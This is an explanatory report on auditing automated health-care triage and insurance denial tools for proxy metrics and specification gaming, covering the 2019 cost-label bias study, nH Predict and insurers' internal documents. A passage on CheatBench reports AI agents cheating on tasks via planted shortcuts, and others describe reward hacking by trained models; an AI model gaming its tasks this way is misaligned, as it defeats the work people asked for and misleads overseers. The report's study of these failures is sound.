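# Auditing automated triage and care denial in health care for specification gaming and proxy metrics

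## What do automated triage and denial systems do, and what is specification gaming?

Automated triage and denial systems are software that helps decide which patients staff see first, who gets extra help, and which care an insurer will pay for. Triage means sorting patients by urgency or need. In utilization review, a payer checks whether care is medically necessary, before, during or after treatment. The best-known form is prior authorization, in which the insurer decides beforehand whether it will pay. Triage and utilization review are both older than machine learning, but software now does a good part of the work. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large US health insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims.

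Automated triage and denial systems cannot directly measure what their owners care about, such as urgency or medical necessity, so they use proxies. A system can score well on a proxy while patients do badly. An auditor's job is to find out whether and where this has happened.

### One patient, from the front door to the nursing home

A hypothetical 82-year-old woman belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private insurance plan that delivers US Medicare benefits for a fixed payment per member. She falls at home, and an ambulance brings her to an emergency department with a painful hip. A nurse takes her vital signs and gives her a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Even without software, this level can reflect more than urgency. One widely used scale, the Emergency Severity Index, combines how acutely ill a patient is with how many tests and treatments staff expect to use, as *Is Artificial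 Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* explains.

Some hospitals add a software recommendation at this point. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied a tool in three US emergency departments. It uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems to predict three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or a stay in intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with an explanation, and can overrule it.

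Much of a patient's visit depends on the level, since patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track and patients at level 3 tend to wait longest. After the three departments introduced the tool, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and revenue rose by $15.4 million. These figures measure patient flow and revenue, so they would look just as good if nurses had undertriaged some of the patients newly sent to the fast track (rated them as less urgent than they were).

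Our patient has a broken hip. A surgeon repairs it, and some days later the hospital wants to move her to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides short-term nursing and therapy after illness or surgery. Her Medicare Advantage plan will almost certainly have to approve the move first. The health policy organisation KFF found that 95% of Medicare Advantage enrollees are in plans that require prior authorization for such stays, which cost traditional Medicare about $16,000 each on average in 2023. The hospital sends the plan a request with her records, and the plan may review it in-house or pass it to a contractor. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that one contractor, naviHealth, processed half of the requests it examined.

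Software can now pull facts from a patient's record, compare them with the coverage criteria, and either approve the request or route it to a person. Insurers such as UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna say that AI never denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, a medical billing company, calls this technically true but argues that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Her company works for hospitals, which are on the other side of this dispute, but her description fits what the government has asked for. Since January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has been testing WISeR, a programme in which technology companies review requests for a short list of procedures in traditional Medicare. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked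 Questions*, the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible, with a human clinician reviewing every refusal.

Only refusals therefore need a person's signature. For Medicare Advantage, this requirement comes from a federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.566 (as published by FindLaw), which requires a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review an adverse decision on medical necessity before the plan issues it. In a February 2024 memo, CMS added that algorithms may assist with coverage decisions. But the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) reported that, under the memo, a decision based on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, physician's recommendations or notes would break the rules.

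It is less clear how much the signature protects her. The regulation sets no minimum time for the review and does not specify what the reviewer must read. Mello and colleagues worry that when software assembles and summarises the evidence, the reviewer starts with an idea of the right answer. If the plan approves the stay, insurers also review whether ongoing care is still necessary (concurrent review). Support at home may matter most for an 82-year-old with a mended hip, but Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) points out that tools for estimating when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on it.

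### After a refusal

From here on, a wrong denial means a plan's refusal of care that met the coverage criteria in force. Such a denial may never be discovered unless someone appeals.

Medicare's guide, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, sets out five levels of appeal. The patient, her representative or her doctor first has 65 days to ask the plan to reconsider. The plan then has 30 days to answer a request about care she has not yet had, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm her. For a woman in a hospital bed, a 30-day wait is close to a refusal. A plan that upholds its refusal must automatically forward the case to an outside reviewer. That reviewer has been C2C Innovative Solutions since May 2026, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. The next levels are a hearing before an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal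 court. In 2026 the amount in dispute must be at least $200 for the hearing and $1,960 for the court, and a typical nursing stay easily exceeds both.

In WISeR, by contrast, a refusal of prior authorization is called a "non-affirmation". Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor may resubmit the request as often as they like and may ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition (a peer-to-peer review). Formal appeal rights begin only if the doctor provides the service anyway, bills for it and has the claim denied. Counts of denied claims or appeals therefore miss cases where the doctor gives up after a non-affirmation. Requests that are incomplete or outside the programme fall into a separate category, dismissal, and nobody reviews them for medical necessity.

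### Rules, predictive models and language models

People tend to call all of this software "the algorithm", which hides differences that an auditor has to care about.

A fixed rule is a written condition that always gives the same answer for the same facts. For example, a Medicare policy from the insurer Centene ranks the sources of medical-necessity criteria and directs reviewers to use the highest-ranked source that has guidance on the case. Anyone with the text can work out which source applies to a given patient, although applying its criteria may still take clinical judgment.

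Developers train a predictive model on past cases, each with a recorded outcome called the label, and the model learns which inputs go with which outcomes. For a new patient, it returns a number, such as a 30% chance of admission, and someone has to choose the threshold at which that number changes the patient's care.

Language models work on the text of the medical record. They can extract a blood pressure from a page of notes, summarise a hospital stay, match the summary to coverage criteria or draft the letter. They may also leave out a relevant line or state something that the record does not contain. Such errors can weaken the safeguards described above because they change the evidence that the human reviewer sees before signing. A single request can pass through all three kinds of software.

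### Proxy metrics and specification gaming

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Proxies are unavoidable, and many are good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the machine-learning literature, calls a proxy misspecified when it does not rank possible outcomes in the same order as the true objective.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues also applied the idea to people, such as a student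 who copies another's homework. This report uses the term for a trained model, a company or a person meeting a stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose.

Current systems do this in more elaborate ways. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave nine AI agents tasks that called for honest work and planted a way to cheat in most of them. For example, an agent asked to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken could find a file with the coordinates. Overall cheating rates ranged from about 11% to 78%, and explicit reminders to work honestly reduced cheating but did not reliably stop it. None of the ten task categories involves triage or insurance, so these figures don't measure how often an insurer's software cheats. A model that only returns a risk score has no files to search, so the results are more relevant to agents that read records and take actions,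 which the industry is moving toward.

### Three ways to miss the goal, and how they differ from error

In health care the gap between measure and purpose has three main sources.

One problem is a badly chosen training label, such as hospital admission used as a label for urgency. A man with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes but go home the same evening without surgery, intensive care or admission. A model trained on those outcomes may learn to rate patients like him as low risk. A frail patient may be admitted mainly because nobody is at home to look after her. In the best-known case, a programme predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. The same problem arises in coverage decisions, where a model trained on an insurer's past denials in effect treats them as correct.

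Another source is a rule whose wording doesn't match its purpose. WISeR exists to reduce care that lacks clinical support, but its guide allows a non-affirmation when a request contains technical errors, so a patient who meets every clinical criterion can still receive one. The requirement that a physician review each refusal has a similar weakness, because a quick look at a summary may satisfy its wording.

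The remaining source is people or firms responding to a reward. The companies in WISeR receive a share of the savings from their reviews. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that the Government Accountability Office found the calculation uses "requests that did not result in a paid claim", which includes both correct refusals and wrong ones that nobody contests. CMS has built in audits and penalties to guard against this. Hospitals also respond to rewards. Sutter describes them adding clinical detail to requests in the hope of getting automatic approval.

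Random error looks different from all of these. Two nurses may rate the same patient differently, or an important symptom may not yet have appeared. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* lists both variation between raters and incomplete early information among the ordinary limits of triage. Random mistakes fall in both directions, and a second independent reading will catch many of them. A bad label produces mistakes that cluster on the same kind of patient, and training on more data labelled the same way only increases the model's confidence in them. A badly worded rule fails the same way whenever the same facts recur. When a reward influences decisions, the mistakes lean towards whatever pays, and they should shift when the payment terms change.

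*Better Call Reward* (2026) illustrates specification gaming with a legal reasoning model whose training rewarded surface features of good legal writing and carried no penalty for declining to commit to an answer. In the paper's phrase, the model "optimised correctly for the wrong objective". It became wordier, cited more and was always non-committal.

The categories blur in practice. A software bug that denies care at random is not gaming. But if a company promptly fixes the bugs that cost it money and is slow to fix the ones that save it money, the remaining errors will mostly favor the company, even though nobody designed them.

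### Goodhart's law in a small example

Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Part of this effect occurs even when no one behaves badly.

A hypothetical clinic has 900 patients, of whom 300 have a true need of 1, 300 a need of 2 and 300 a need of 3. The clinic cannot observe need, only a score equal to need plus an error. Within each group, the error is −1 for 100 patients, 0 for 100 and +1 for 100. The clinic gives extra help to the patients with the highest scores.

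| Patients selected | Average score (proxy) | Average need (goal) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 600 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| Top 300 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Top 100 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The score is right on average across all 900 patients, but it overstates need by more as the clinic selects more strictly. A patient reaches a score of 4 only by having both a high need and an error in her favour, so choosing the top scores also means choosing the largest of these errors. Selection still helps here, since average need rises from 2 to 3, but the clinic would overestimate how needy its chosen patients are.

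Now suppose a medical practice learns which entries in the record raise the score. It adds three points to each of the 100 patients who have a need of 1 and a score of 2. They now score 5 and fill all of the top 100 places. Average need among the selected patients drops to 1, below the average of 2 that random selection would give. The proxy has gone up while the true objective has gotten worse, which is the stricter condition that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sets for reward hacking, the machine-learning term for gaming a reward.

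*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a scheme by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in which the pure-noise variant is called "regressional" and the deliberate one "adversarial". The paper also cites earlier work finding that the gap between a proxy and its goal widens with the pressure to optimise, and that the gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a large gap alone that someone gamed the metric deliberately.

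Someone can also degrade the measurement itself. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this from the ordinary shifting of effort towards whatever the evaluator measures, though its analysis of how capable AI agents might come to do it is conjecture. For example, a health insurer that sent vaguer denial letters would probably face fewer appeals, and so fewer recorded reversals, even if its decisions were no better.

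### What an audit can examine

An auditor has four things to look at: the rule, the model, the workflow and the incentive.

For the woman with the hip fracture, an auditor examines the rule by getting the coverage criteria in force on the day of the request and asking whether a patient could fail the wording while plainly needing the care. To examine the model, the auditor finds out what label its developers used, which facts about her were missing from its input, where the threshold is set and which patients it makes errors on. The workflow is everything around the model, and the auditor examines it through logs showing which requests went through automatically, what the physician had on screen, how long the review took and how often physicians departed from the recommendation. To find the incentive, the auditor looks at contracts, bonuses and staff targets.

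Checking only one of these is risky because each can look acceptable while the combination fails. A model might predict the average length of a nursing stay quite accurately, and the written criteria might call for individual judgment. But if a manager marks reviewers down for departing from the prediction, the average becomes a limit, and patients who recover slowly lose coverage. An auditor who checked only the criteria and the model's accuracy would miss this.

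Access is also uneven. Medicare publishes much of its coverage policy, so outsiders can often read the rule, but private organizations hold most of the rest. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI.

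## What goes wrong when a system predicts cost instead of need?

A hospital looking for its sickest patients might reasonably start with those it expects to cost the most, since patients who cost a lot are usually ill. But patients generate costs only when they get care, so a model that predicts cost will rate someone who is ill but never reaches a specialist as healthier than they are. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the best-known demonstration of this problem, examined software that US health systems were using to decide who got extra help.

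### The 2019 study

The software picked patients for "high-risk care management", which gives chronically ill people dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the people who will benefit most. They assume those are the people with the greatest needs, and they buy a score to find them. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

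The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later health records. The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Each year, the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to produce a risk score. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

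To test whether patients with equal scores had equal need, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was supposed to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

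The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They compared White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, swapping them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used health records from the year the score was predicting, which a real model would not have when making its prediction. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the gap, and the replacement models the researchers built produced a much lower share.

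### Why an accurate model was wrong

The algorithm was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

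Cost tracked illness differently for Black and white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients, with less spending on inpatient surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to patients' relationships with their doctors. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

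If two patients are equally ill but one will cost $1,800 less, a perfect cost model must rank that patient lower. Making the cost model more accurate would not have helped, because, as the researchers put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

This could happen without anyone gaming the system, and the choice of cost as the label was defensible. The programmes existed partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it graded them on how well they predicted cost. Cost is also convenient to use. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that many data sets include it and that it needs no cleaning.

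### What changed with a different label

The researchers next trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label, and tested them on patients not used in training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
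| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform fairly similarly by ordinary measures, and a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A hospital concerned only with money has a reason to prefer the model in the middle row, because care management tends to raise spending on primary care and home health, and any savings come from preventing emergencies.

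Doctors could have corrected for the score's bias, since they decided on most referrals. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random from among those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the actual share. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. So in this programme, human review did very little to correct the under-enrolment of Black patients that came from predicting cost.

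### What the vendor and others did next

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

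The paper did not name the product. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. New York's financial services and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", which was true but did not address whether it discriminated. According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, especially the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures do little to support that defence, at least in the one hospital studied. Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS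 & more to address bias* reported that two US senators, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden, then wrote to CMS and the Federal Trade Commission to ask how widespread the problem was.

Another vendor, the actuarial firm Milliman, applied the study's definition of bias in 2020 to two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare populations. It reported no indication of racial bias, but a company's test of its own product is weak evidence. In 2021 UnitedHealth Group backed a kidney-function equation that leaves out race, as part of an internal group's work on clinical bias. That change removes an input from a formula and doesn't address what a model predicts.

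The 2019 paper presented the combined index as a first step towards a later version of the product. Its figures describe one hospital's patients more than a decade ago, so its method is more useful today than its figures.

### The label-choice audit

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turned the study into instructions for an audit that any organisation could follow, with five core steps.

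1. **State the ideal target.** Ask what decision the score informs and what the decision-maker would most want to know. For care management, this is whose health is likely to get worse.
2. **State the actual label.** This can take some digging. In the playbook's example, a team leader says that the tool predicts "risk", and the auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's costs.
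3. **Measure the gap at each score level.** Choose a separate measure of need and work out its average among patients with the same score.
4. **Compare groups.** At each score, subtract one group's average need from the other's. In 2019 the difference was 1.0 condition at the 97th percentile. Repeat the comparison with the actual label. A large gap in need beside a small gap in the label is the mark of a badly chosen label.
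5. **Retrain on other labels**, keeping everything else the same, and see who moves into or out of the selected group. If no better label is available, collect new data or suspend the tool.

The first four steps require only the scores and some outcome data, so a vendor doesn't have to reveal how its model works. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, by members of the same team, presents this as an advantage for regulators, who can leave trade secrets alone. The audit still needs a person, because standard software checks compare predictions with the label and will pass a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing. Slides from 2023 about the playbook work, published by the insurer SCAN Health Plan, report bias "almost everywhere we looked" and say that retraining on a better target could fix almost all of it. They also mention a more basic obstacle, that often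 nobody in an organisation knows which algorithms it is using.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because the separate measure of need is itself a proxy. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating decision-support software before deployment, sets three conditions for this measure. It must not depend on the training label or on the features used to build that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need rather than use of services. It must also come from outside the data pipeline that feeds the model. If no available measure meets all three conditions, *RISED* treats the result as diagnostic and a reason to find a better measure, not as a failed audit.

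The count of chronic conditions doesn't fully pass these tests because it depends on diagnoses, as do the model's inputs. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, notes that clinicians' judgment and limited resources can influence which diagnoses are recorded. If Black patients in the 2019 study had more undiagnosed illness, the count understated their need and the true gap was larger than the published one. The blood pressure and laboratory readings help because they depend less on judgment, although a patient still has to come in for the test.

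### When a proxy can reveal unfairness

The audit uses something observable, such as diagnosed conditions, to judge a model against something that nobody observes directly. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, worked out when this inference is sound. They call a score fair on some outcome if, among people with the same score, the outcome is distributed in the same way in every group. (This is one of several fairness measures, which a later section compares.)

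The test for whether a proxy is biased depends on whether the proxy is an effect or a cause of the true target. A downstream proxy is an effect, as high blood sugar is an effect of diabetes. It is unbiased if it does not differ by group among people with the same true need. Spending fails this test because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. An upstream proxy is a cause, as high blood pressure is a cause of strokes. It is unbiased if the true target does not differ by group among people with the same value of the proxy.

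| Proxy used in the audit | If the score is fair on the proxy | If the score is unfair on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream, unbiased | Fair on the true target, under extra assumptions | Unfair on the true target |
| Upstream, unbiased | Fair on the true target | Unfair on the true target, under extra assumptions |
| Downstream, biased | Unfair on the true target, under extra assumptions | No conclusion |

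The reasoning behind the first row is that if need has the same distribution in both groups at a given score, then so does anything that depends only on need and noise unrelated to group. So if such a proxy differs between the groups at that score, need differs too. The reverse inference is less reliable because a noisy proxy can look the same in both groups while need differs. In the paper's simulations, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed the smaller violation.

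The third row is easy to misread. If equally ill patients differ in cost but patients with equal scores do not, then patients with equal scores must generally differ in illness, so finding no cost difference at equal scores is a warning sign.

Mhasawade and colleagues tested this on synthetic data that the 2019 researchers had released in place of the confidential records. They trained a cost model without race as an input. At the same score, White patients cost more than Black patients, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. A well-meaning developer might add race to the model to close the gap in cost. Doing so evened out costs but widened the gap in illness, because the model could now lower Black patients' scores to match their lower spending.

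Adding race to a model sometimes helps. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a risk score that relied on family history, which participants under-reported to degrees that varied by race. Including race improved the predictions for Black participants and raised their share of the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The fault in that score was in an input rather than the label, so an auditor should settle whether the label is sound before judging whether race belongs in the model.

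The causal approach has a serious limit, which the paper acknowledges. It needs at least one unbiased proxy, and data alone cannot show which proxy is unbiased. Someone has to justify the choice from knowledge of how patients get ill, diagnosed and treated.

### Re-audits in 2025 and 2026

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the synthetic data. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of each patient's number of chronic conditions, then sorted patients into "pockets" with similar predictors of illness. Across all patients, the score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the observed 1.36. But in the pocket of patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, about a third of all patients, it predicted an average of 0.78 too few conditions per patient, while in the four healthier pockets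 it predicted too many. For the sickest 3%, it predicted 4.3 conditions when patients had 7.7.

This separates two effects that the original comparison had combined. About 49% of Black patients' records fell in the hypertension pocket, where the score failed everyone, compared with 33% of White patients'. Within that pocket, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. The researchers' own cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit of race alone would have missed. Training on illness instead of cost removed this gap and most of the racial gap.

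Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, looked for an easier way to screen labels. Their method estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group. If the patients a label marks as high-risk are alike across groups, the estimates should be similar. With only 1,024 patients, the method found a clear difference between Black and White high-risk patients when the label was total cost, and no significant difference when it was chronic conditions. This could help an auditor rank candidate labels early, but the method can miss a label that is equally wrong for both groups.

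We can learn little from either paper about products now on sale. Modenesi and colleagues say that their findings describe the released data, and that checking a model against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome.

### The same audit for other labels

Admission to intensive care is a common label for triage tools, including the one from the three emergency departments described earlier. The ideal target is something like "would come to serious harm without rapid treatment". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the general problem that decision-makers care about what would happen under different circumstances, but a data set records only what did happen. A patient may stay on an ordinary ward because intensive care is full, because she has declined it, or because emergency staff treated her so well that she no longer needs it. In each case the label understates how urgent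 her case was. An auditor could compare how often patients with equal scores needed time-critical treatment anywhere in the hospital, separating busy days from quiet ones.

Some triage scales include resource use, which is closer to cost than to need. A small hospital with no scanner at night will do fewer scans, and a patient who struggles to describe her symptoms may get fewer tests than she needs. A model trained on these records learns local supply and habit along with need. Auditors should compare patients with equal scores at different hospitals or hours, using a later confirmed diagnosis as the measure of need.

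Past approvals are the most troubling label for coverage decisions. The model should predict whether a request met the coverage criteria in force, but the label records whether a reviewer approved it. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 old requests for nursing home stays, of which 700 met the criteria. Its reviewers refused the 300 that did not, and they also wrongly refused 100 of the 700, all for patients with dementia who were recovering slowly. A model that imitates the reviewers perfectly will agree with every past decision and keep refusing patients like those 100. A model that applies the criteria correctly will agree with only 90% of past decisions, so the usual test, which measures that agreement, will rank it lower.

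Random mistakes would do less damage. If the reviewers had refused 100 of the 700 at random, they would still have approved six out of seven similar patients, and a model that follows the more common decision would approve them all. A model trained on past decisions therefore tends to repeat the reviewers' systematic errors but not their random ones.

Removing dementia from the inputs might not help either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses a model that perfectly estimates a biased label. The bias it inherits depends on how much the label favours one group and how well the remaining inputs reveal group membership. A list of medications can reveal dementia quite well, so the bias could remain, just as the 2019 algorithm produced a racial gap without using race.

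A vendor that reports 95% agreement with an insurer's past decisions has therefore shown only that its model's decisions usually match those of the old reviewers. To learn whether the decisions are right, an auditor needs clinicians to judge a sample of the same requests against the criteria, without seeing what the insurer decided.

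## What rewards push a denial system towards wrong denials?

A system trained on a sensible label can still produce wrong denials if the people who run it gain from refusing care. In Medicare Advantage they usually do, because a plan gets a fixed payment for each member, so refusing a nursing home stay leaves it with more money whether or not the refusal was right. Suppose a plan wrongly refuses stays that cost $16,000 each, and one patient in ten gets the refusal reversed. The plan still saves an average of $14,400 per refusal, minus the cost of handling appeals and of any cheaper care it covers instead. This doesn't show that a plan acts dishonestly, but wrong refusals cost it little, so it has little reason to look for them.

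### A forecast that became a limit

The best-documented case involves nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. It bases the forecast on similar people among about six million earlier patients, matched on facts such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The tool comes from naviHealth, the contractor that handled half of the requests HHS OIG examined. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020.

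Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT brought it to public attention in *Denied by AI* (2023). They described an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder, for whom the tool forecast a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. A judge ruled more than a year later that the insurer owed her the money.

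Any forecast of recovery will be wrong for some patients, so one bad forecast proves little. Ross and Herman's more important finding, reported later in 2023, was that naviHealth managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and then narrowed the margin to 1%. Former employees said they could lose their jobs for missing the target.

For a forecast of 16.6 days, a 1% margin is about four hours. Nobody can predict an old person's recovery from a fracture that closely, so staff could hit such a target only by making the stay fit the forecast. If managers applied the margin to the average across many patients, staff could allow for one patient's slow recovery only if another patient left early.

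In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, everyone has a forecast of 17 days, but half need 12 days and half need 22. The forecast is therefore right on average. The quick patients leave when they are ready, and the plan stops paying for the slow ones on day 17. The slow patients lose a total of 250 days of care, and the average stay falls to 14.5 days. The forecast also looks more accurate than it was, because it was wrong by five days for every patient but now exactly matches half of the recorded stays. If a developer retrains the model on those records, they will be training it to predict that slow patients are ready to leave on day 17.

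UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes it as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This may accurately describe the written procedure, but it doesn't address the staff target, which would give the forecast a lot of influence even if no one formally used it to decide. Congressional investigators also obtained a naviHealth presentation from January 2022 in which a coordinator completes nH Predict to determine the "optimal" placement for a sample patient who is still in hospital.

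In November 2023, families of UnitedHealth members sued the company in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company let the tool override doctors' judgment and that the tool has a 90% error rate, a figure based on reversed denials. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced most of the claims. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go forward, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence.

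Those two claims are narrower than publicity around the case suggests. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the dispute is largely about whether the company kept that promise. The families could win without showing that the forecasts were inaccurate. The judge decided only which claims could proceed and did not find that nH Predict had caused any wrong denial.

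### What the insurers' own documents show

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the widest view inside the companies. The staff worked from more than 280,000 pages they obtained from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm), Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. Together these companies covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members.

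UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Post-acute care is what patients get after a hospital stay, for example in a nursing home or rehabilitation hospital. The company's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019.

The company was automating its reviews over the same period. In early 2021 it tested an "auto authorization" model. According to an internal committee's minutes, reviewers handled cases faster and also refused more of them, because the model found evidence for refusal that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. In April 2021 a committee approved another tool after hearing that it cut six to ten minutes from the average review, with a doctor or nurse still verifying the main evidence.

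The explanation in the minutes could be correct, since software that searches a whole record will find things that a hurried nurse overlooks. But records also contain overlooked reasons to approve, so we might expect a tool that searched equally well for both to change some decisions in each direction. Only a blind rereading of the cases on which the model and the first reviewer disagreed could have shown whether the extra denials were right.

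We also can't be sure how much of the rise came from automation. Humana relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic, and if UnitedHealthcare did too, 2020 would be an unusually low starting point. The comparison with 2019 suggests that this doesn't fully explain the rise, at least for nursing homes. But naviHealth also took over the management of post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare's members in these years, so the staff, the contractor and the software all changed at the same time. Nor can we tell from a rising refusal rate how many of the refusals were wrong. UnitedHealthcare replied that the staff report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare criteria that call for closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

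The documents are better evidence of what the companies were trying to achieve. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict whether patients would appeal a denial of post-acute care and whether the appeal would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct doubtful denials before issuing them, or to find denials that nobody was likely to contest. To tell which, an auditor would have to see what happened to the flagged cases.

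In a May 2019 presentation, CVS calculated that refusing requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million the previous year. It later tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that using it could reduce profits, because the model approved too many cases that the company thought should be refused. CVS called these "Mistake" approvals, and they were ten times as common for post-acute care as for acute hospital admissions. In March 2022, CVS decided that a plan to require prior authorization less often would lose too much in savings, and set the plan aside.

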